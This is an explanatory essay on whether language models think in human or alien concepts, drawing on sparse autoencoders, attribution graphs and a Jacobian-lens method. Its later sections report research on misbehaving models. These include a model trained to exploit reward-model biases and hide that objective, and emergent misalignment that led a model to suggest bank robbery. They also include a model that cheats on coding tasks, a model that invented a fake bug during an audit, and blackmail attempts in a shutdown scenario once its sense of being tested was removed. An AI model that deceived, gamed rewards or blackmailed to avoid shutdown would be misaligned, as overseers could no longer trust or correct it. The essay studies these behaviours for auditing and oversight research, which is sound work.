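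In earlier work, replacing an activation with its reconstruction did more damage than a random change of the same size, which suggested that the reconstruction error was special. Engels and colleagues report that later researchers found no such difference when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. Models are apparently more sensitive to changes in the directions in which their activations normally vary, whether or not those changes remove a concept.

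### What would point to foreign concepts

None of this is direct evidence of alien concepts in the missing part, and most of it has a more ordinary explanation, but it doesn't rule them out either. Engels and colleagues project that some linear error would remain even with extremely large dictionaries, and nobody knows what that error contains.

The ordinary explanations limit where alien concepts could be. An alien concept that was common, strong, sparse and represented by a single direction would probably already have a feature, and researchers would find it among the features they can't label. To be in the missing part, it would have to be rare, weak, dense or curved. Familiar concepts can have all these properties too, so finding one of them in a missing piece doesn't show that the piece represents an alien concept.

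One useful test would compare new features with familiar concepts of the same rarity. As dictionaries grow, they should gain features for rarer boroughs, diseases and chemical compounds. If a growing share of the new features had consistent effects but could not be adequately described, even at length, that would support the view that models use alien concepts. Researchers would first have to rule out feature splitting and absorption, which also become more common in larger dictionaries, and check that the features appear in dictionaries trained with different random seeds.

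The location of the errors could also help show whether dictionaries are missing rare human knowledge. Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries have high errors on mostly the same tokens as small ones. If the missing part is rare human knowledge, these tokens should be concentrated in specialist passages, and dictionaries trained on the relevant field should reconstruct them much better. It would be more surprising if the errors remained large in ordinary passages where the model predicts the next word much better than people do, and if restoring the missing part also restored that advantage.

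Researchers could also test this idea by training specialised dictionaries for two fields, one where a model outperforms human experts and one where it doesn't, using the same amount of text and number of features for each. Rare human concepts, curved surfaces and encoder mistakes should leave gaps in what both dictionaries capture. If the gap were persistently larger in the field where the model outperforms experts, that would be evidence for alien concepts, especially if another model could learn the missing distinctions from examples but the experts could not.

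## Familiar concepts in unfamiliar computations

Even if people recognised every feature in a complete dictionary, the model might combine those features in ways no person would. Knowing that a model has a feature for numbers ending in 6, for example, doesn't tell us how the model adds. The view that language models think mostly in human terms assumes that they combine concepts roughly as people do. The computations that researchers understand best give mixed evidence for that assumption.

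### Tracing a computation

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the output. To build one, researchers replace part of each layer with transcoder features, so that the computation runs through units they can inspect. They also hold fixed the pattern of attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions. Each feature's direct effect on a later feature's input is then its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. For example, a feature with activity 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 1. The researchers draw each contribution as an arrow, omit the least important ones, and test the result by turning features up or down in the original model.

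Transcoder features don't reproduce the original layers exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes, which stand for the difference. Error nodes have arrows leading out but none leading in, because nobody knows which features produced the error. The graph therefore doesn't show where the part of the computation that passes through them came from.

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small part of the model's computation. The published examples come from the more readable cases. The other three quarters didn't necessarily involve alien computations, because a graph can also fail when too much of the effect passes through error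 nodes, or when the important step was selecting where to attend, which the method takes as given.

### Adding 36 and 59

One of those examples is the sum 36 + 59, which Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku computes along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds another for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be rough because any value less than 5 away from the true sum leads to the right answer.

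When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The attribution graph has no step that carries a 1. The description probably differs from the computation because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic by predicting the right answers.

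Every step of the procedure is easy to understand, and a person could learn it in a few minutes. People already use both halves separately, for instance to check whether a bill looks right. The procedure therefore combines familiar concepts in a foreign way. Still, nobody could have worked it out from the features' labels alone, and the model's own account would have been misleading.

It is unclear how much a language model's way of adding differs from a person's. Most adults who add 6 and 9 remember that the answer is 15, and can't say how their brains retrieved it. The method taught in school describes the steps they are aware of, so some of the difference between those steps and a model's internal workings comes from comparing different levels of detail.

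Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give an account of addition that looks much less human. They studied three other models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that each represents a number n approximately as

h(n) = C · (n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T), …) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where the matrix C places these values in the model's activation space. The first value grows steadily with n, while each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle once every T numbers. Together they trace a helix.

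A model can add numbers in this form by adding their angles. On the circle for T = 10, each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the circle for T = 100, each step is 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. The researchers call this method the Clock algorithm. People do something similar when they work out that three hours after eleven o'clock is two o'clock.

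As part of their evidence, they patched the fitted helix into a model in place of its original activations, and it had much of the same effect on the answer. But they couldn't identify the exact operations the models use to turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for the sum.

The two accounts concern different models, but they could describe the same kind of process. How human a computation seems depends partly on how researchers divide it up. A feature for numbers ending in 6 covers one short stretch of the circle for T = 10. Researchers who looked at such features one at a time would find a table of familiar facts about last digits, but they would find a rotation if they looked at the whole circle.

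### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that people would do by eye. To predict the next token in text with lines of a fixed width, a language model has to predict where each line breaks. It can't see the page and isn't given the lengths of its tokens, so it has to infer the width from earlier lines, track the number of characters in the current line, and determine whether the next word will fit.

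The researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions of the residual stream. Each feature covers a stretch of this curve. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is at a particular location. The model represents the line's width along a similar curve. Some attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention in each layer, rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two match when the line is nearly full.

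The model then compares the space left with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities at nearly right angles, which makes the decision simple. If r is the number of characters left and w is the length of the next word, including the space before it, the model should break the line when

w − r > 0

and in a plane with r on one axis and w on the other, a single straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't. With 6 characters left, for example, "beautiful" needs 10 and has to go on the next line.

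Anyone who has used a typewriter understands running out of space, but the model's method of rotating one curve to compare it with another is unfamiliar.

### Features described by what they do

A label based on the text that activates a feature can leave out the feature's role in computations like these. Two papers from 2026 start from features' effects instead.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work from the weights of the model and the SAE, without any text. To find which output tokens a feature promotes, they multiply its direction by W_U, the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into a score for each token:

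token scores = norm(dᵢ) · W_U

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before this step. They count a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar to each other in spelling and in how the model represents their meaning, and if a few tokens dominate its scores. For example, a feature that promotes "freezer", "frozen" and "ice" counts as semantic.

On average, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed. The share was highest in the early and late layers and lowest in the middle. A test on Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B paired features that passed with comparable features that failed. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the feature that passed changed the score of its top token more than removing the one that failed.

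The three-quarters figure depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by hand, at the median of one chosen layer, so it doesn't measure how many features are alien. A feature can also fail because its concept is broad. For example, a feature for landmarks in San Francisco might promote "bridge", "Alcatraz" and "bay", which look nothing alike.

Some features also have a role that no list of tokens could capture, which is to steer the attention of the next layer. An attention head compares a query from each position, which expresses what that position is looking for, with a key from every position it can look at. If feature i contributes qᵢ to the query and feature j contributes kⱼ to the key, the score for the pair is

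sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of dimensions the head uses. Liu and Deng identified features whose queries would concentrate over 95% of their attention on ten other features, and features whose keys would attract a large share of attention from several queries. When they removed one of the first group, the median effect on attention was at least 43 times that of removing a matched feature. For the second group, it was at least 9 times.

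In both Gemma models, the number of these features rises and falls every two layers, which matches the models' alternation between attention to nearby text and attention to all earlier text. Llama 3.1 8B has neither this alternation nor this pattern. These features seem to reflect how engineers built the model more than how people think, but the description "makes later positions look here" is still easy to understand.

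Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ask whether removing a feature has the same effect every time. They compare features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, with features tied to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They call the first kind value-like and the second pointer-like, after the programming term for a variable that holds the location of some data instead of the data itself. For each text in which a feature is active, they calculate

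Δ = token scores without the feature − token scores with it

and examine whether the resulting changes point in a consistent direction.

Pointer-like features from three SAE designs were selected in Gemma-2-2B for staying active across almost all examples of four tasks. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to pairs of words, and the model has to give the right label for a new list containing one of the pairs. Removing nine such features from a TopK SAE lowered accuracy on this task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

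These features clearly matter, but their effects rarely have a fixed direction. The selection produced 239 features, counting each feature once for every task it served. For 159 of them, the effects fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for. Of the other 80, 74 had diffuse effects, and only three pushed the output in one consistent direction. The lack of a fixed direction makes sense for a feature involved in copying, since it has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

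Features tied to facts had more structure. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of those with enough data had effects confined to a few directions. A single consistent direction was again very rare, with 25 cases in more than 10,000 features.

One way to tell whether a feature is noise or a concept the model uses is to check whether changing it has a consistent effect, but these results complicate that test. Researchers who averaged the effects of a copying feature over many prompts might find nothing and discard it as noise. The operation stays the same across prompts, but they would have to know the operation to recognise the pattern. A model could therefore contain features for operations people have never thought of, and current tests would tend to miss them. Hoang and colleagues found no such operation, but they chose their tasks in advance and studied only one layer of one small model.

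### The words a model is ready to say

Models seem unable to describe the unfamiliar computations found in them so far. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude models handle a small part of their internal activity differently from the rest (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They looked for representations that a model could put into words if asked, and found that the model also uses them to reason.

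Their method is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers take the activation h at layer ℓ and position t, and calculate how a small change in it would affect the final layer at that position and every later position t′ in the text. They then average over positions and over a thousand pieces of text:

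J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Averaging across texts distinguishes a direction that generally makes the model more likely to say a word from one that does so only in a particular text. Suppose a small step in some direction raises the score of "spider" by about 1 in each of three texts. The average is then about 1, and the direction counts as connected with the word. If the same step raises the score by 3 in one text and lowers it by 1.5 in the other two, the average is 0, and the direction doesn't count as connected with the word.

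To apply the lens to an activation, the researchers use this average in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which rank every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to say it. The top words are often in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, they include "ERROR" when Claude reads code that contains a bug, and "secretly" in a model trained to write sabotaged code.

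Each token has its own direction, or J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so any activation could be reproduced by some combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by adding together a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set nearest to it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives meaningful results from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the next word.

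The J-space component explains at most 10% of the variance in activations at any layer measured, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

### Changing what the model is thinking of

To test whether this small share matters more than the rest, the researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They built a vector for each concept by taking the activation just before Claude answers "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

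Next, they replaced the concept Claude had chosen with another, changing only the part inside the J-space or only the part outside it, and scaling both changes to the same size. The new concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they changed the inside part and in 5% when they changed the outside part. Even the outside part's effect seemed to pass through the J-space, because it vanished when they kept the change from spreading there.

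This result is less surprising than it looks from the numbers, because the researchers chose the J-space for its effect on words and so had good reason to expect that it would affect which word Claude says. A better test is whether Claude uses the J-space for something other than speaking.

In one such test, Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears near the top of the lens's list, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the comparison between inside and outside parts on 90 similar questions, using vectors for the unstated step that were built without the lens.

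| Part swapped | Naming a chosen item | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the two-step questions, a swap counted as successful only if the new answer became the most likely one. The difference between inside and outside is smaller for these questions, but the inside part still accounts for most of the effect with only about 10–15% of the variance.

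Longer calculations also follow the steps a person would write down. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the top of Claude Opus 4.5's list was 21 at first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 only near the end. But the lens doesn't show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. It may have used something like the parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a calculation can go through familiar steps even if the model works out each one in a way that people wouldn't.

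### What the model can do without it

The researchers also suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, find answers in a passage, and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero in the strongest version of the test. It also got much worse at translating, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets, where it did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact.

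The results for factual recall were mixed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, lists simple factual recall among the things Claude does without its J-space, which fits the multiple-choice scores. But when the model had to produce its own answers to trivia questions, suppressing the J-space lowered its score well below Haiku's.

A model can also use the same information in both ways. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

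The researchers found the same division when they returned to counting characters. While Claude was breaking lines at the right width, numbers were almost completely absent from the J-space. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there, and Claude answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65 but had no effect on where it broke lines. The model evidently keeps a count that it uses without words, and makes a version available in words when a question requires it.

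Anthropic thinks Claude's internals have organised themselves "in a way that is reminiscent of our own minds". It is comparing Claude to the brain as described by global workspace theory, which holds that specialised, unconscious systems do most of the brain's work and that we become aware of information when it enters a small shared workspace. The experiments support a similar division of labour in Claude. But two minds could both have a workspace and fill it with different concepts, so the resemblance alone is not evidence that Claude thinks in human concepts.

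### Why "unspoken" does not mean "alien"

People can understand concepts that a model uses but can't readily report. For example, Claude uses character counts to break lines without having them in its J-space, but people understand the concept and have worked out much of the mechanism. So the fact that over 90% of the variance lies outside the J-space, where the model can't readily report it, doesn't by itself show that models are mostly alien.

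Grammar gives more examples. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" didn't appear near the top of the lens's list anywhere in the passage. It did appear there when they asked which part of speech would come next. They found similar results for tense and for British versus American spelling. Most people use the grammar of their first language correctly without being able to state its rules, but linguists can describe those rules.

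The researchers also examined SAE features. Only a small fraction had directions that aligned with the J-space, and the rest mostly handled syntax and bookkeeping, such as tracking position or format. This suggests that much of what lies outside the J-space is mundane. The evidence doesn't cover everything there, because only features in the SAE's dictionary can be sorted, and dictionaries miss part of every activation.

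The words attached to J-lens vectors don't prove that Claude's concepts are familiar, because the method starts from the vocabulary and so gives every vector a word. If Claude had a foreign concept that made it slightly more likely to say several ordinary words, the lens would list those words, and a researcher might mistake them for the concept. Swapping one vector for another provides some evidence against this mistake. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave the capital, language and continent of China, as expected if the vector stands for the country. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Claude may do arithmetic with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of a number may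 not match the vector for the number's name.

### Limits of the Jacobian lens

The lens's most obvious limit is that it has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so the lens can show only "black". To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for about 12,700 common words by averaging the model's activations at the ends of passages that each word would naturally complete. These vectors worked about equally well for short and long words, but they sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate steps. They also depend on a list of human words chosen in advance, so they don't help find a concept that has no name.

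Another experimental version trains a model to describe activations in short phrases. For one email in a blackmail test scenario, its output included "personal leverage over him". Phrases can express far more than single words, and a foreign concept might be easier to recognise from a set of them. This version still left 69% of the variance unexplained, on a measure that gives rare directions more weight than usual.

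The lens also lists words without showing how the model relates them. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all near the top, a reader can guess how they fit together, but the model might relate them in some other way. A list of ordinary words could therefore conceal an unfamiliar computation.

The researchers also cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They call the tasks that don't need it automatic, but concede that these only partly match the tasks that are automatic for people. Almost all the main results come from Anthropic's own models, but the researchers have released their code and a demonstration on open models, so others can check how widely the results hold.

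At some positions, the researchers can't make sense of the top words on the list. They don't know whether these lists are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content they have failed to recognise, and they haven't measured how common such lists are. These unreadable lists may be one of the better places to look for alien concepts. A useful first step would be to collect those that recur in many texts and test them like features nobody can label, first by intervening on them and then by asking people to learn the pattern from examples.

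## Whether goal-relevant representations are human concepts

An unfamiliar concept is more worrying if it determines what a model is trying to achieve than if it only affects how the model adds numbers, since the model still gets the right sum. Yudkowsky also expects an AI's goal-related concepts to differ most from ours. Researchers have looked inside models for representations connected with hidden objectives, malice and the suspicion of being tested, and most of what they report has a human name. How strongly this suggests that the concepts themselves are human depends on the search methods used.

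### Representing, using and pursuing a concept

A feature for deception could be evidence for several claims. The weakest is that the model represents deception, as it must to follow a novel about a con artist. A stronger claim is that the representation influences what the model does, perhaps by making the con artist's dialogue more convincing when the model writes the next chapter. The strongest is that the model pursues deception, choosing whatever reply would leave someone with a false belief and switching from a lie to a misleading truth if the lie seemed likely to fail.

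Templeton and colleagues found features for treachery, manipulation and secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warned against confusing "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world".

Their experiments do show that features influence what Claude writes. When they clamped the secrecy feature to five times its highest natural value, Claude planned in its written notes to lie to the user. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have done so. Turning up a feature for inner conflict made it reveal the word and admit that it couldn't forget. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Since two features with different labels corrected the same false statement, we can't tell from the correction which concept, if either, was involved when Claude made the statement.

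The researchers also looked at which features activate when people ask Claude about itself. They found features for destructive AI, entrapment and ghosts, among others. They point out that this doesn't imply malicious goals, since Claude might use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that Anthropic trained it to be harmless.

### A model with a planted objective

Goal pursuit is easier to study in a model whose objective researchers already know. In 2025, Samuel Marks and coworkers trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. One supposed bias was towards chocolate in recipes. The model learned about these biases and catered to them, but hid this from users. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

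That success rate doesn't measure how much SAE features contributed, because the teams had other tools too. The researchers had also trained the SAE on the documents that taught the model about the biases, an advantage that an ordinary audit might lack.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a standard SAE. They first trained Llama on documents describing 52 biases, then trained it to prefer responses that exploited 47 of them, and finally trained it to resist questions about its objective. The finished model also exploited the other five biases, although it had only been trained on descriptions of them and never rewarded for acting on them. This is evidence that it pursued a goal defined by the concept of a reward model's bias.

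To look for signs of the objective, the researchers ranked SAE features by how active they were on the token that introduces the assistant's reply. One of the top 20 was active where the model put a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active on the documents describing the biases.

In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and to some text about machine learning. Anyone searching the dictionary's labels for a hidden objective would probably have passed over it. Its new role is easy to explain to someone who knows about the biases, but without that knowledge, decimal places, films and voting would look like an arbitrary mixture. An alien objective might produce a similar list, with no document to explain it.

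The replication shows when the feature is active but not that it drives the behaviour, and the researchers are unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small follow-up, chose features by a statistical test instead of by their labels. After correcting for the number of features tested, it found 43 whose activity differed between concealing and confessing responses. Some of the concealment features seem to come from the deceptive training, while others reflect language patterns the original model already had. The test could find a feature with a baffling label, but only if its activity followed a distinction that people had drawn in advance.

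### The villain nobody asked for

Planted objectives begin as descriptions in English, so it isn't surprising that researchers can describe what they find. Emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow kind of bad output makes it behave badly in general, is more informative. Researchers first saw this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

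In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained to give bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activity as it processed ordinary pre-training text. They ran 44 test questions through the models before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose. They then added the direction of each of the top 1,000 features to the original GPT-4o's activity to see how misaligned its answers became. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects at strengths that made no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They worked out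 what these ten features represent only after selecting them.

The most powerful feature, which the researchers call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Among the models studied, the change in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest.

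Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice. They also found the effect when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. A reward is a number and contains no example of a villain to imitate, but some of the models rewarded for wrong answers referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

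This is the best evidence so far that a representation behind a model's bad behaviour can be a human concept. The researchers chose the bad advice, but the model supplied the villain. The method could still have missed a foreign concept at several points:

- A grading model measured misalignment by looking for malice, illegality and similar human categories. A feature that made GPT-4o pursue something people don't recognise might have scored zero, or made the answers look incoherent.
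- The SAE learned its features from pre-training text, because the researchers expected the important representations to form there. A concept that first appeared during fine-tuning might have had no feature.
- They were explaining a behaviour they already knew about, which was easy to detect and which followed a brief period of fine-tuning. The researchers themselves call this a relatively straightforward case.

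The labels of the final ten features are also uneven. Two of them, "mixed-genre textual corpus" and "English first-person reflective prose and dialogue", don't explain why their features should make a model malicious. The second feature may have a simple explanation, since the output words most aligned with it include "relish", "joy" and the fragment "pervers", which might suit a gloating narrator. But an alien concept would also produce a strong effect with a poor description, so these features deserve a closer look.

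No single label fully describes what the fine-tuned models do. The toxic persona feature, for example, increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour.

### Incriminating words

A different method, the Jacobian lens, lists the words a model is disposed to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies it to two models trained to misbehave. One was trained on documents about cheating on programming tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and became more broadly misaligned. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words from a fixed list, such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly", appeared near the top of the lens's output as the model began to reply. The words appeared often in this model and hardly ever in a comparison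 model without this training.

These words were already common after the model was trained on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. At that stage they could reflect the training text about cheating rather than a plan to cheat. Reinforcement learning made them more common, which fits a plan to cheat better but doesn't rule out the influence of the documents.

The other model was the one that Marks and coworkers had trained to please reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model. That question is unrelated to any of the biases, so the model seems to represent its objective even when it can't pursue it. The researchers knew to count those two words because they knew the objective. Otherwise, they would have had to notice two ordinary words among many others, such as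 "chat" and "assistant".

Anthropic has also used the lens on its production models. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model switched to this plan, and "fake" as it wrote that it would "add" the bug. "Fake" fits, but any reader who understood the situation might think of the same word, so the readout alone can't show what Claude was aiming at.

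### The suspicion of being tested

In one case, the researchers tested whether such words influence a decision. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. As Claude read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for words like the last two and collected 30 responses to each of six versions of the scenario.

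| | Words intact | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Claude's good behaviour therefore depended partly on a concept that people share, the difference between a real situation and a staged one. But Claude still refused to commit blackmail in 167 of the 180 altered runs, generally on the grounds that it is wrong. The experiment identifies one influence on the decision but not the others.

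A training experiment gives more direct evidence about the concepts behind Claude's choices. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to. They tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had planted a bug in code and had to report its progress. The training lowered the model's average score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but made no difference to the model without the training.

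Here human ethical concepts clearly influence what the model does. But training on text full of these concepts had put them there, so the result shows that a model's choices can depend on them, not that they usually do. Results were more mixed in a second test, where Claude was instructed to deceive users. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 such words raised it only to 0.23, so much of the improvement depended on something else. Removing the same words also raised the score of the model before this training, from 0.38 to 0.48, which suggests its behaviour already depended partly on these concepts.

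### Emotions that belong to anyone

Representations of emotion might also include concepts that guide choices, since people's emotions are closely tied to what they want. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant.

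So an active direction for desperation, like the guilt feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, may only reflect someone Claude is reading about. But the overlap counts against the idea that a model learns our more personal concepts only as facts about other people and uses something quite different for itself. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests this overlap is to be expected because training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. If so, the overlap might be weaker in a system that wasn't trained to play such a character.

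### Searching by label

Dictionaries are too large to read through, so most researchers use labels to help them choose which features to examine. Templeton and colleagues mainly used prompts about the concept they wanted to find, in some cases asking Claude to write examples of concepts such as AIs pretending to be good. Automatic labels then helped them quickly see which active features were relevant.

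Even studies that first rank features without using their descriptions often use those descriptions to choose among them later. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranked features by how much fine-tuning changed their activity and took the 200 largest increases in each subject area. The researchers then selected features by hand, giving priority to those whose descriptions mentioned jailbreaks, harmful content, deception or mockery. Suppose that 20 of the 200 had such descriptions and nobody could interpret the other 180. The final list would contain only familiar concepts, whether the 180 were noise or the most important part of the change.

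AuditBench has a similar filter. It is a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. The SAE tool showed the agent only the places in the text where the active features shared a theme, and discarded the rest as probable noise. This makes sense when every hidden behaviour can be described in one line, but it would also discard traces of a behaviour that couldn't be.

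SAEs gave the agent little benefit overall, even on these behaviours. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue. SAEs did help with one model that opposed AI regulation, raising the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though several other tools reached 14 or 15. With a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the agent was shown an SAE feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming but didn't connect it to the model's behaviour. If investigators can miss a familiar objective even when they have a relevant feature, their failure to report alien objectives is weak evidence that there are none.

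### A label that fails where it matters

A goal representation with an accurate human label may still differ from the human concept in the cases that decide what a model does. Suppose a customer service model has a feature labelled "the customer's problem is solved" and chooses the reply for which this feature is most active. One day the refund system is down, and the model considers 50 possible replies. For 49 of them, the feature's activity is between 0 and 8 and correctly reflects how far the reply would solve the problem. The other reply falsely tells the customer that the refund is on its way. It solves nothing, but the feature's activity is 9, so the model chooses it.

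The label is right about 98% of the replies, but the model sends the one that the label is wrong about. This happens because a system that searches for the highest-scoring option tends to find options whose scores are too high, so a small mismatch can have a large effect on its choices. The system is more likely to find such an option when it can consider more options and stranger ones.

In this example, a person could still state the real rule, perhaps that the customer leaves satisfied. If the concept were alien, people might see only a series of odd decisions. An automated test of the label wouldn't help in either case if it used ordinary conversations, where solving a customer's problem and leaving them satisfied usually go together.

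### What a foreign goal would look like

If a dictionary contained a feature for an alien goal, that feature should have a large effect on the model's choices, have a similar effect in many contexts, and be hard to describe. Each property can also have ordinary causes. Removing a fragment of a massive activation can badly disrupt the model, a feature for the first option in a list could affect all kinds of choices, and many features have poor labels because nobody has tried hard to write better ones. A feature with all three properties would be much harder to explain in these ways.

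The difficulty is to measure the effect without first saying what the goal is. One way would be to give the model thousands of choices between two options on unrelated subjects, pick one option at random in each and call it A, and raise the feature's activity while the model reads about A. The effect of feature i is then

effectᵢ = average of (log-odds of choosing A with feature i raised − log-odds without the change)

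If raising the feature moves the chance of choosing A from 50% to 80%, the log-odds rise from 0 to ln 4, or about 1.4. A feature that counts in favour of an option should have a positive effect whatever A is, and one that counts against it a negative effect. A feature that only represents a subject should have little consistent effect.

Researchers could then combine the features that have the largest effects with others that are active equally often but have little effect. People who didn't know which were which would describe them all, and the researchers would test the descriptions on new text, including hard negatives. If the influential features were as easy to describe as the others, that would support the view that models use human concepts to make choices. If they were much harder to describe, the next step would be to check whether they recur in other dictionaries and whether people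 can learn them from examples.

None of the studies described here did this. Wang and colleagues came closest, since they selected features by their effects before interpreting them. But they measured effects on misalignment rather than on decisions in general, and they knew the features' effects when they described them.

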